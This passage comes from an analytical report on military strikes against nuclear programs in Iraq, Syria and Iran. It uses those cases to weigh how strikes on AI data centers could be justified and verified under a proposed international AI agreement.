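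For Iraq to build a bomb by 1991 with plutonium from Osirak, France would have had to miss or overlook the diversion for years. Iraqi scientists would also have had to finish designing the weapon by then, which a much larger staff failed to do in reality. Reiter argues, as a fallback to his main case, that even if the reactor had made plenty of plutonium and Iraq had evaded the inspectors, the unsolved design problems would probably have delayed a working bomb until some years after the Gulf War. Hamza has claimed that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990 if Israel had not attacked, but he would have to explain how 400 people could have made faster progress than the several thousand who later worked on the program.

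Braut-Hegghammer's evidence supports a better argument for the raid. If Osirak was a training ground, the raid deprived Iraq of the experience it needed to run a larger, secret reactor later. Yet Iraq started planning one in 1985 and had essentially abandoned it by 1988, partly because the money was going to enrichment. The IAEA found that the work never got past theoretical studies. Without the raid, Iraq might have had more money and experience for this reactor, but it would also have had less reason to start one, and the design relied on parts salvaged from Osirak.

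The raid's effect also depends heavily on what Saddam would have done without it. He was at war with Iran until 1988 and feared Israel's nuclear weapons, so he might well have ordered a large secret enrichment program sometime in the 1980s. In that case the raid removed the reactor with little downside. Reiter accepts that strict inspections might eventually have pushed Iraq toward secret work, but he thinks the bombing did so sooner.

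Tamsett replies that Iraq tried for ten years after the raid to build a nuclear weapon and failed. He argues that enrichment posed problems of supply, science and engineering that Iraq could not solve, and that foreign suppliers became warier. Iraq did lose its French supplier because of the raid, but it still obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and other equipment from Japan and Yugoslavia. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* notes that UN inspectors who arrived after the Gulf War were surprised by how close Iraq had come to succeeding, which makes it hard to call the problems insoluble.

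On this evidence, the raid probably did not save time overall. It closed a slow, widely watched route to a bomb and helped start a larger effort that hardly anyone was watching. That effort ended because Saddam decided to invade Kuwait, which had nothing to do with Osirak and which no Israeli planner could have counted on in 1981. Ford, who views the raid more favorably, likewise concludes that a strike can at best gain time for other policies. For most of the 1980s, the outside world did little with that time because it did not know the program existed.

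### Sixteen attacks compared

Osirak is one case, and its details could mislead, so Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, from the Allied operations against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway to Israel's raid on Al Kibar. They asked whether the attacks had delayed the target state's ability to build a bomb, and compared peacetime strikes with strikes during a war between attacker and target.

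In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found that the peacetime strikes had caused some delay, though a modest one. The wartime strikes were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann and Kreps give the example of 1991, when the United States and its allies bombed Iraq for weeks with limited effect on the nuclear program because they did not know which facilities existed.

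The finding about peacetime is less solid than the number 16 suggests. By Fuhrmann and Kreps's own count, only the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria took place in peacetime, and Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer dispute the Iraqi case. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a benefit. Fuhrmann and Kreps give weight to the stigma a strike can attach to a program, citing France's refusal to help Iraq afterwards. Reiter thinks losing French help hardly mattered, because the reactor would not have led to a bomb anyway.

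The effect of a strike seems to depend more on the stage of the program than on the number of bombs. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her brief that a state that has only begun a program may find rebuilding too expensive and suppliers hard to replace. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. She expects mixed results when a state is still working toward mastery. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis and admits that the target's other security worries also affect the outcome.

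Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude from their cases that the strikes that delayed a nuclear program came long before any threat was imminent, when an attacker has the weakest legal case and can expect the most condemnation. Yudkowsky's plan has the same difficulty because it allows a strike on a cluster still under construction.

### From an open program to a hidden one

Before June 1981, France and the IAEA knew where Iraq's reactor was, who worked there and how much uranium it held. Ten years later Iraq had a much larger program, and the coalition that was bombing the country could not find much of it. The raid was only partly responsible for that change, because Saddam had wanted a weapon since the 1970s and might have hidden the program without it. But he learned from the raid that an openly declared site was a target. He could also show inspectors the ruined reactor as evidence that the danger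 had passed. Braut-Hegghammer warns of this false sense of security, which can lead other governments to stop looking.

Other countries drew the same lesson. Reiter names North Korea and Iran among those that set out to disperse and hide their nuclear facilities after the strike, and Ford therefore expected later strikes to cause shorter delays.

An AI developer whose data center had been bombed would have a similar motive to put its next accelerators somewhere less conspicuous. If the host country had never accepted inspection, the attacker would lose only the ability to watch the building from outside. Bombing a data center that inspectors already visited would be closer to the Iraqi case, because the owner could then expel them or, like Iraq, keep showing them the bombed site.

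## How certain the attackers were before the 2007 strike on Al Kibar

France had sold Iraq the Osirak reactor openly, so in 1981 Israel knew what it was bombing. Syria built its reactor at Al Kibar in secret, and American analysts spent years working out what the building was. By the summer of 2007 they were sure it was a reactor and much less sure that Syria had a weapons program. American and Israeli leaders drew different conclusions from this evidence.

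The fullest public account is *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a press briefing that unnamed American officials gave on 24 April. The officials had a reason to present a strong case, since they hoped publicity would help American negotiators in talks with North Korea. But they were frank about its weak points, and inspectors have since confirmed that the building was a reactor.

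### How analysts found the building

American agencies got their first clues in 2001, when they learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. Older reports, which analysts had not understood when they came in, then suggested the contacts had begun around 1997. By 2003 analysts thought the cooperation was probably nuclear, given who was taking part, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where.

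In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building in a canyon near the Euphrates. Its exterior was already complete, and they could see none of the usual signs of a reactor, such as a large electrical supply, heavy ventilation or, most importantly, a cooling system. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise the shape of the reactor hall, and an earth mound blocked the view from the canyon floor.

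Syria's purchases were ambiguous too. It had sought pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, and said they were for civilian, non-nuclear use. The IAEA (2010) assessed that they could also support the construction of a reactor. Until the spring of 2007, the Americans found the building and its visitors suspicious but had no proof of what was inside.

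### What the photographs showed

That spring they obtained dozens of photographs taken with handheld cameras inside and outside the building at several stages of construction. The officials would not say who had taken them or which country's agency had acquired them. Analysts checked that the photographs showed the right building by matching its windows, doors and wall openings to the satellite images. In one case they traced a crawlspace in the photographs to a wall, then to a window with a ventilation duct, and found the same duct in the satellite images.

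The photographs showed a reinforced-concrete vessel with a steel liner and vertical tubes in its top for control rods and fuel. These are features of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, in which graphite slows the neutrons and carbon dioxide removes the heat. Such a reactor is well suited to producing plutonium, and it runs on natural uranium, so its owner needs no enrichment plant. Iraq had asked France for this type before settling for the Osirak reactor.

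The tubes were arranged much like those in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and without its false roof the building had a similar outline. The officials said that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. A reporter objected that the design came from Calder Hall, a British reactor, and had long been available, so Syria might have managed without North Korean help. The likeness was excellent evidence that the building held a reactor but weaker evidence that North Korea had helped to build it. To show North Korea's involvement, the officials relied more on a decade of contacts, including what they believed was a shipment from North Korea to the site in 2006.

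Analysts also considered innocent uses for the building, but making plutonium was the only use that made sense to them. The building had no power lines, so it was not a power station, and the site lacked the fuel storage and turbines of an oil-fired plant. No pipes led away to irrigate fields, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research.

### Why fuelling set a deadline

In early August 2007 Syria finished the outside of the pump house and pipeline that would bring cooling water from the river. After that, Syria could start the reactor without any further work that a satellite could see. The officials expected weeks or months of testing first, but they had to assume that Syria could switch it on at any time.

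A strike after start-up would have been far more dangerous. Fresh natural-uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but running the reactor fills it with intensely radioactive products, which bombs could have scattered along the Euphrates. Begin had made the same argument about Baghdad in 1981. Loading the fuel does not itself create this danger, but it was the last major step before start-up, and an attacker could not count on seeing either from outside.

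The attackers did face a deadline. Grossi said in September 2026 that only the fuel had yet to be loaded, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026).

### Sure of the reactor, less sure of its purpose

American intelligence agencies told President George W. Bush they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters. They had medium confidence that North Korea was helping to build this particular reactor, and only low confidence that the plutonium was meant for a weapons program.

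The analysts believed that Syria had a weapons program, but they gave that judgment low confidence because they had little direct evidence for it. They had found no sign of a warhead design or a plant to reprocess the reactor's used fuel, and Syria would have needed both to make a bomb. When a reporter said that the reactor made no sense without a reprocessing plant, one of the officials agreed.

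The case for a weapons program therefore depended on ruling out other explanations. Syria had taken a great risk and spent a lot of money on a reactor that was good for little except making plutonium, which such a country could use for little except bombs. This is a strong argument, but a similar one had failed badly in Iraq, where governments took Saddam's secrecy for proof that he had weapons. The officials said that separating evidence from assessment was a lesson of "previous experience", presumably in Iraq. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, separated the two less carefully, saying there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not intended for peaceful purposes.

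### Why Bush declined and Olmert acted

Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked Bush to bomb the building. Bush wrote in his memoir, Decision Points, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. Vice President Dick Cheney wrote in his own memoir that he had argued for an American strike and that nobody else at the meeting supported him.

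Bush preferred to use diplomacy, backed by the threat of force, to have the reactor dismantled or permanently disabled before it began operating. But to begin talks, the United States would have had to reveal that it knew about the reactor, and President Bashar al-Assad could then have started it while the talks went on.

Israel saw a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and decided to attack alone. According to the background briefing, it neither asked for nor received a "green light" from Washington. The two governments had shared their intelligence and largely agreed on the facts, but Bush wanted good evidence of what the reactor was for, while for Olmert it was enough that a hostile neighbor would soon be able to make plutonium. Four years after invading Iraq over weapons that did not exist, the United States had good reason to fear making another false accusation, whereas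 Israel had more to fear from waiting too long.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor early on 6 September 2007, and both Israel and Syria kept largely silent about what it had been. On 10 October Syria blew up what was left of the building to hide the evidence. The demolition stripped away the lighter parts and exposed the heavy concrete structures around the reactor. Satellites photographed these structures before Syria buried the site, and the images confirmed much of what the earlier photographs had shown.

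### What inspectors found later

The IAEA took far longer to reach a conclusion. Inspectors visited the cleared site in June 2008, after which Syria stopped cooperating. In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, told its board that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared (UN News, *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says*, 2011). The board then found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations. The IAEA (2012) could offer no assessment of three other suspicious locations.

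That changed after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government gave inspectors access. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* reports that samples the agency took in 2024 showed processed uranium at one of the three locations. On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the agency about a site it had never declared. Grossi said inspectors had to "tear down walls" there to reach the nuclear material, according to Liechtenstein (2026), *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Zappei (2026), *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*.

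Fifty-five tonnes is roughly one full load for a reactor of Yongbyon's size. In 2008 American officials could not tell reporters where Syria would get its fuel. The IAEA now says Syria made the fuel itself, at a plant it had also kept secret. If the fuel rods were ready by September 2007, the reactor may have been only weeks from starting, but the date Syria made them is not public.

The agency also supplied some of the missing evidence that had kept confidence in the weapons judgment low. It linked one location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). But Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* notes that the agency does not state that Syria ever ran a reprocessing plant or separated any plutonium. Grossi called the reactor a very serious proliferation concern but said that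 intentions "cannot be judged".

| Judgment given to Bush | Confidence at the time of the strike | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a reactor | High | Confirmed by the IAEA in 2026 |
| Syria and North Korea are cooperating on nuclear matters | High | No full account from either country |
| North Korea is helping to build this reactor | Medium | Higher US confidence after the strike; details of North Korea's role still unknown |
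| The reactor is for a weapons program | Low | A location linked to planned reprocessing; no warhead work made public |

Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor, so the raid did more lasting damage than the one on Osirak. Syria's whole plutonium effort depended on one building, which it had relied on North Korea to help build. The case fits well with Braut-Hegghammer's suggestion that a state new to nuclear work may find rebuilding too expensive. Syria kept the fuel for almost 19 years, but it was useless without a reactor. The raid was not the only obstacle to rebuilding. A civil war began in 2011, Islamic State later held much of the province, and it is hard to imagine Syria building a reactor there in those years even without the raid.

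The IAEA's board closed the case on 9 September 2026 (Reuters, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026), but several points remain open. Workers were still excavating the reactor site in December, and Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, notes that no UN panel is left to trace North Korea's part. In September the agency was also still waiting for sample results from two other locations, where inspectors had found no nuclear material or equipment.

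### What satellites show of a data center

A large AI data center is much easier to find than the building at Al Kibar was. Epoch AI, a research organization, has published a database of the largest centers since late 2025, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is especially useful because it usually stands outside or on the roof. Analysts can estimate the power from the cooling, and the number of chips from the power. The lack of visible cooling at Al Kibar was one reason the analysts could not identify the building.

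These estimates show what a site can do. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts and each Nvidia H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The site would then hold around 70,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they would take about ten hours to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for a training run in the MIRI draft agreement. Any other AI data center of that size could do the same, and the images do not show whether this one has.

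Photographs from inside a data center would help much less than those from inside the Syrian reactor did. The tubes and the concrete vessel were decisive because a reactor of that design makes plutonium whatever its owner intends. A server hall full of accelerators looks the same whether the chips are training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or doing research that the agreement permits. Electricity use might give a hint, because customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day and a training run's power use does not. But the pattern would be harder to read at a site that does both kinds of work, or during reinforcement learning, which mixes the two.

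To learn what the chips are doing, an attacker would need the training code, records of the jobs the chips have run, or an employee willing to talk. Like the photographs of Al Kibar, this evidence has to come from inside, but it would go out of date much faster. A picture of the reactor taken during construction was still good evidence in September 2007. A record of a forbidden training run in March would show that the owner had broken the rules, but by June the same chips might be running a translation service.

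An attacker could thus be highly confident that a building was a large AI data center but have little direct evidence of a forbidden training run. It would not strike under Bush's standard, but it might under Olmert's, because the site could be used to do the harm. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal also required only that a country outside the agreement be building a cluster. Olmert's standard was reasonable at Al Kibar largely because the reactor had no other plausible use. Applied to data centers, it would allow strikes on every large one in every country that had not joined the agreement.

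MIRI's drafts partly avoid this problem by forbidding unmonitored clusters, because it is much easier to prove that a cluster is unmonitored than that it was used for a forbidden training run. A host country with a harmless data center could protect it by letting inspectors in. Inspectors in Syria likewise settled a years-long argument among outsiders within weeks of the government's letter.

### A deadline nobody can see

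The attackers at Al Kibar could tell that time was short because the pump house was finished. There is no such sign when a data center finishes a training run, and copying the weights to another city changes nothing that a satellite could photograph. This is also a problem for theories that rivals will deter each other by threatening sabotage, since they would first have to notice the project.

If Israel had waited until the reactor was running, a strike would have risked spreading radioactivity, but it could still have stopped most of the plutonium production. Syria would also have needed time to irradiate the fuel, and then a plant to reprocess it. A strike on a data center, however, would come too late to take the model away if the owner had already copied the finished weights elsewhere.

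For example, the owner of a 100-megawatt data center in a country outside the agreement might say it runs a translation service, while intelligence suggests it may be training a forbidden model. If the coalition bombs the data center and the owner was telling the truth, the coalition has killed staff and cut off customers for nothing, and other countries have learned that honest use does not protect them. If the coalition waits and the owner was lying, the finished weights may be on storage drives elsewhere by the time proof arrives.

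A government has to decide how much worse it would be to leave a forbidden run alone than to bomb a lawful site. If it thinks the first error would be four times as bad, and it leaves aside the war that any strike might start, it should strike once it puts the chance of a forbidden run above 20%. At 20%, the expected harm from striking equals the expected harm from holding back. If the government always struck at exactly that point, four out of five of its targets would be lawful.

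Waiting would improve the evidence, but it would also give the owner time to copy the model. If there is an even chance that a copy is already elsewhere, and a strike would then achieve nothing, the strike is worth half as much as before. The government would now need to be more than one-third sure. Waiting therefore weakens the case for a strike unless the evidence improves faster than the model spreads.

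The result depends heavily on the figure of four. Someone who believes, as Yudkowsky does, that the forbidden model could kill everyone would set the figure far higher and strike on slight evidence. CNAS's view that the United States could survive being second to AGI implies a much lower figure, and so a strike only with something close to proof. Better satellite images would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad the outcome would be.

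## What bombing left of Iran's buried and scattered nuclear program

Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 was a much harder target than Syria's plutonium program, which ended when a single building was destroyed. Iran had three working enrichment plants, all at least partly underground, centrifuge workshops in several cities, and a stock of uranium already close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed most of the known sites that month and some of them again in 2026. The attacks stopped all known enrichment, but most of the uranium probably survived, and Iran has not let inspectors check on it since.

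### The program on 12 June 2025

IAEA inspectors were still visiting Iran's plants in the week of the first strikes, so there are good figures for the declared part of the program. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports more than 20,000 centrifuges, linked in 125 chains called cascades. The largest plant, in buried halls at Natanz, enriched uranium to up to 5%. A pilot plant on the same site and a plant at Fordow, inside a mountain south-west of Tehran, enriched it to up to 60%.

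Isfahan was the center for the chemical work. A plant there turned uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The complex could also turn uranium into metal, which a bomb requires. Iran stored some of its most highly enriched uranium in tunnels it had dug under a nearby mountain in about 2005.

The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attack began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms since 17 May, a rate of about one bomb's worth every five weeks. Iran also had about 8,600 kilograms enriched to 20% or less.

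Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% usually used in weapons. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant that kept all seven would have to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but most of the work still comes before 60%. A country that already has 60% uranium therefore needs far fewer centrifuges to reach 90% than one starting from ore.

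### How depth and dispersal protect a program

Rock absorbs the force of an explosion, so a bomb that flattens a workshop may do nothing to a hall deep inside a mountain. Israel had no weapon that could reach Fordow, according to *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*, a 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The United States had one, the GBU-57, which weighs about 13.6 tonnes and burrows into the ground before it explodes. Only the B-2 bomber can carry it.

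The bomb was also useless without knowledge of the site. Proto Thema's *«Θεέ μου, είναι η Τεχεράνη»*, a Greek account based on an American military magazine, dates the planning to 2009, when US intelligence noticed suspicious construction in the mountains. American specialists then studied Fordow for about 15 years, but had to revise the plan in the last days before the strike because Iran had started sealing parts of the site with concrete.

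Dispersal gave Iran less protection than the number of its sites suggests. Natanz and Fordow could partly substitute for each other, but many of the other sites handled different steps of the same process. Without the conversion plant at Isfahan, for example, Iran could not make new gas for any of its centrifuges. Spreading the steps of a process over several sites gives an attacker several ways to stop it. Dispersal protected the enriched uranium much better, since Iran kept it at more than one site and could move it.

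### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began the attack on 13 June 2025. Its aircraft destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz, along with the site's transformers and generators, and hit centrifuge workshops in Karaj, Tehran and Isfahan. According to an Israeli ambassador cited by CSIS, Israel also killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists that month, nine of them in the first wave.

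On 22 June American B-2s dropped 12 of the big bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz. CSIS counted six craters at Fordow, two bombs to each, and concluded from old construction images that the targets were ventilation shafts. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* used the same method at Natanz and found that the bombs had probably gone straight into the main enrichment hall. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso published it in November 2025 at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows nuclear programs by satellite.

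The United States used cruise missiles at Isfahan. Together, the American and Israeli strikes hit more than two dozen buildings there, including the conversion plant, and damaged the tunnel entrances. No outsider has seen how much damage there is inside the tunnels.

The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, did less damage to the nuclear program. Its strikes mainly hit conventional military targets, although Israel also hit several important nuclear sites, according to Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites*, which relays a May 2026 Reuters report. The strikes targeted the entrances to the underground halls at Natanz. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reported in August 2026 that analysts thought the attackers might be trying to seal off the plant and any uranium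 inside. Around Fordow, the strikes mostly hit air defenses and a nearby research center.

An attack on 29 March also damaged Iran's plutonium route, badly damaging a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. The damage is described in the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

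### The enrichment plants

The bombing was most successful against the enrichment plants, destroying or badly damaging all three that were running in June 2025. In September 2025, Albright's institute concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, Iran International reported. A centrifuge spins so fast that a heavy shock or sudden power loss can wreck it, so the bombs did not have to hit every machine.

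Two months later Albright and colleagues saw hardly any repairs. The power supply at Natanz was still in ruins, and soil still blocked the tunnel entrances at Fordow. Iran had taken at least 19 cooling units from the Natanz ventilation system and scattered them around the site, probably to protect them from another attack. It could not have removed them if the halls had been running.

Some centrifuges may still have survived. Unnamed sources told The Jerusalem Post in September 2026 that a "sizable number" were intact deep underground. That seems to conflict with the institute's finding, unless some of them were never installed. Iran stopped letting the IAEA monitor centrifuge production in February 2021 and removed the agency's cameras in June 2022, so nobody outside Iran knows how many spare machines it built.

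The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, estimates that about 100 advanced centrifuges could turn part of the 60% stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within weeks. That is about 0.5% of the centrifuges Iran had installed, so even if the attackers destroyed 99% of them, the rest could be enough, provided Iran had the right type and could get at the uranium.

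This part of the Iranian case applies well to AI. Destroying most of the accelerators early in a project may set it back a long way. Once the model is trained, most of the work is done, as it is when uranium has been enriched to 60%. An attacker would then have to destroy nearly all of the accelerators, because the owner would need only a few to continue.

### The uranium

The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the 60% uranium is intact, ThePrint reported in February 2026. Grossi said in March that the Isfahan tunnels had held a little over 200 kilograms at the last inspection and that the material was probably still there, according to The National. He thought some of the stock elsewhere might have been destroyed. Albright's institute puts 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, which would leave at least 74 at Natanz. The agency had seen a convoy leave Fordow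 shortly before the 2025 war, apparently carrying a substantial amount, which may explain part of the difference between the two Isfahan figures.

Anyone who can reach the uranium can easily move it, because most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. On the first day of the attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran would have to declare any transfer, and Iran has declared none.

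Analysts disagree about how badly the Isfahan tunnels were damaged. The National describes them as the one target that seems to have escaped serious damage, while Albright and colleagues think the damage inside could be severe. By November 2025 Iran had reopened the northern entrance and built two thick barriers in front of it, apparently to stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the complex. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can reach the uranium through a narrow access point.

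There is no public evidence that Iran has removed any of the uranium. The Jerusalem Post's sources said it was not easily accessible and that a secret tunnel to it could take months or years to dig, but that a tenth of the stock might be enough for a bomb. The United States watches the site constantly, so Iran would risk another attack by sending trucks to retrieve it. This protection depends on the surveillance being reliable and continuing for as long as the uranium is there.

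Iran might not need to enrich the material further to build a bomb. In Scientific American's *U.S.’s and Israel’s war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the stock already allows "several" explosive devices with significant yields. CSIS agrees that this is possible but considers it unlikely, since such a device would be too big for a missile and a poor deterrent. Iran would also have to turn the uranium gas into metal, and the strikes on Isfahan probably destroyed its equipment for that.

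An attacker could hardly have destroyed the uranium by bombing without knowing exactly where the cylinders were. According to the US assessment reported by Israel Hayom, substantially damaging the program would require destroying the stock or removing it from Iran, and officials were considering a ground operation to find and take it. In June 2026, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle what happened to the uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over.

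### Scientists and know-how

The killing of scientists was meant to slow any rebuilding. CSIS stresses tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from years of running centrifuges or handling uranium gas and can't learn from a manual. If only a few people have such a skill, killing them can set a project back as much as destroying a building.

Iran probably did not depend on so few people for enrichment. It had operated centrifuges at two large sites for many years and must have trained far more than 14 specialists. The losses may matter more for warhead design, a much smaller field in which US intelligence and the IAEA think Iran stopped its organized work in 2003. Experts cited by Israel Hayom say that nobody can destroy the knowledge itself, but that Iran may now be less able to apply it. There is no good way to test this yet because, as far as outsiders can tell, Iran is not building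 centrifuges in any number or assembling a bomb, and so has had little need for the skills of the people it lost.

Earlier attacks give some idea of how quickly the organization could recover. Israel sabotaged a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, and Iran announced that year that it would build a new one inside a mountain. After a drone attack on the Karaj workshop in June 2021, Iran had moved the work to Isfahan by January 2022, and it later repaired Karaj as well. Taleghan 2, a site linked to weapons research, was destroyed in autumn 2024 and looked almost rebuilt a year later.

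In those cases Iran lost one site at a time and could draw on the others. In June 2025 it lost most of them within 12 days, and Karaj was still rubble in November. Albright and colleagues also point out that rebuilding would take much imported equipment, which has been harder to get since UN sanctions returned in the autumn of 2025. But they saw extensive clearing at three bombed sites linked to weapons work, where Iran seemed to be salvaging equipment, either to rebuild or to remove evidence.

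### Pickaxe Mountain and the plant nobody has seen

After the sabotage of 2020, Iran chose Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La (Pickaxe Mountain), about two kilometers south of Natanz, and said it would assemble several thousand advanced centrifuges a year there. Albright and colleagues think the halls are also large enough for an enrichment plant. They suspect that Iran may have moved uranium from Natanz during the 2025 war into an adjacent set of tunnels, which dates from 2007 and has never had an official purpose.

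Pickaxe Mountain was not hit in either war. *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* (Vujanovic, 2026) reported that the site may lie too deep for American bunker-busters. If so, the only bomb that could reach Fordow might fail there too. Iran began digging at the site five years before anyone dropped that bomb in combat.

What Iran does inside Pickaxe Mountain is unknown. Khaama Press' *Trump Warns Iran Over Possible US Strike on Pickaxe Mountain* reports that the IAEA has never inspected the site. Satellite images from 2026 show more traffic around it than ever before, but analysts cannot tell from them whether Iran has installed centrifuges, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). Iran denies any nuclear activity there and has not answered the agency's requests for information and access.

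In September 2026 Trump said the United States had detected activity at Pickaxe Mountain and might strike it very soon. On 26 November he said in a single sentence that the United States had seen no real activity there and that it "would absolutely hit" the mountain if it resumed its attacks. A strike on those terms would need even less evidence than Olmert had at Al Kibar, where he at least knew the building was a reactor.

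Less is known about a second site, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the war began that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reported that diplomats suspect the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, and Albright and colleagues had reached the same view. If so, Iran has a possible enrichment plant and the largest part of its uranium enriched to 60% inside one mountain. CSIS expects the future of the program to depend on how soon Iran can start enriching there.

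### Seventeen months without inspection

Before the war, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost every day. The agency withdrew them for safety reasons at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution about Iran's program. Inspectors got into most of the undamaged facilities before the second war, but they have not been allowed into any of the bombed ones.

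The agency's guidelines call for checking highly enriched uranium every month. By 13 November 2026, when Grossi sent his latest quarterly report to the board, the agency had not seen the 440.9 kilograms for 17 months. He wrote that it could not conclude that there had been "no diversion of declared nuclear material", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency could not locate the 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material either. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, but the agency might not know if it had.

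Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because of the attacks and continuing threats, which it wrote in February 2026 had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", as quoted by the IAEA (2026). In November it pointed to Trump's public threats against its nuclear sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. It also accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The timing helps its argument, since Israel attacked the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and the second war began one day after another critical report.

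Grossi rejects this and insists that nothing allows Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran also has an obvious interest in keeping outsiders uncertain about the uranium, and the threats give it a respectable excuse to do so. The US State Department strengthened that excuse by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Grossi then had to assure Iran that his inspectors would protect confidential information.

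Under the MIRI drafts, inspection is the main safeguard for a country with a harmless data center. A government that saw what happened to Iran might worry that inspectors would supply a list of targets, whatever they found. To reassure such a government, the coalition would have to show that states that admit inspectors are safer from attack than states that don't. Iran had inspectors in its plants the week it was bombed, though it had kept them away from much of its program since 2021.

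### How long the delay is

Estimates of what the bombing achieved range from total success to a delay of a few months. They differ partly for political reasons, but also because they cover different parts of the program and do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Estimate by | Finding | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025; again April 2026 | Trump | Program "obliterated" | The enrichment plants |
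| June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked | Delay of a few months, by press accounts | First signs of what survived underground |
| Summer 2025 | US intelligence | Nine months to a year from a bomb, up from three to six months | Loss of the plants, survival of the uranium |
| November 2025 | Albright and colleagues | Enrichment "significantly set back"; no figure | The plants and centrifuge workshops |
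| May 2026 | US intelligence | Unchanged since the summer of 2025 | Survival of the uranium |
| August 2026 | James Acton, Carnegie Endowment | Less than a year from a bomb, perhaps much less | Surviving infrastructure |
| August 2026 | Arms Control Association | Weeks from enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | Access to the uranium and about 100 advanced centrifuges |
| September 2026 | Sources of The Jerusalem Post | Delay of "some years in some ways" | The plants and weapons workshops |

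The leaked assessment came within days of the American strikes and was labeled low confidence. David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, warned against reading too much into it, and later satellite evidence of heavy damage to the plants supports his caution. Trump's word, "obliterated," is roughly fair for some of the buildings but not for the uranium, which his vice president said in June 2025 that Iran probably still had.

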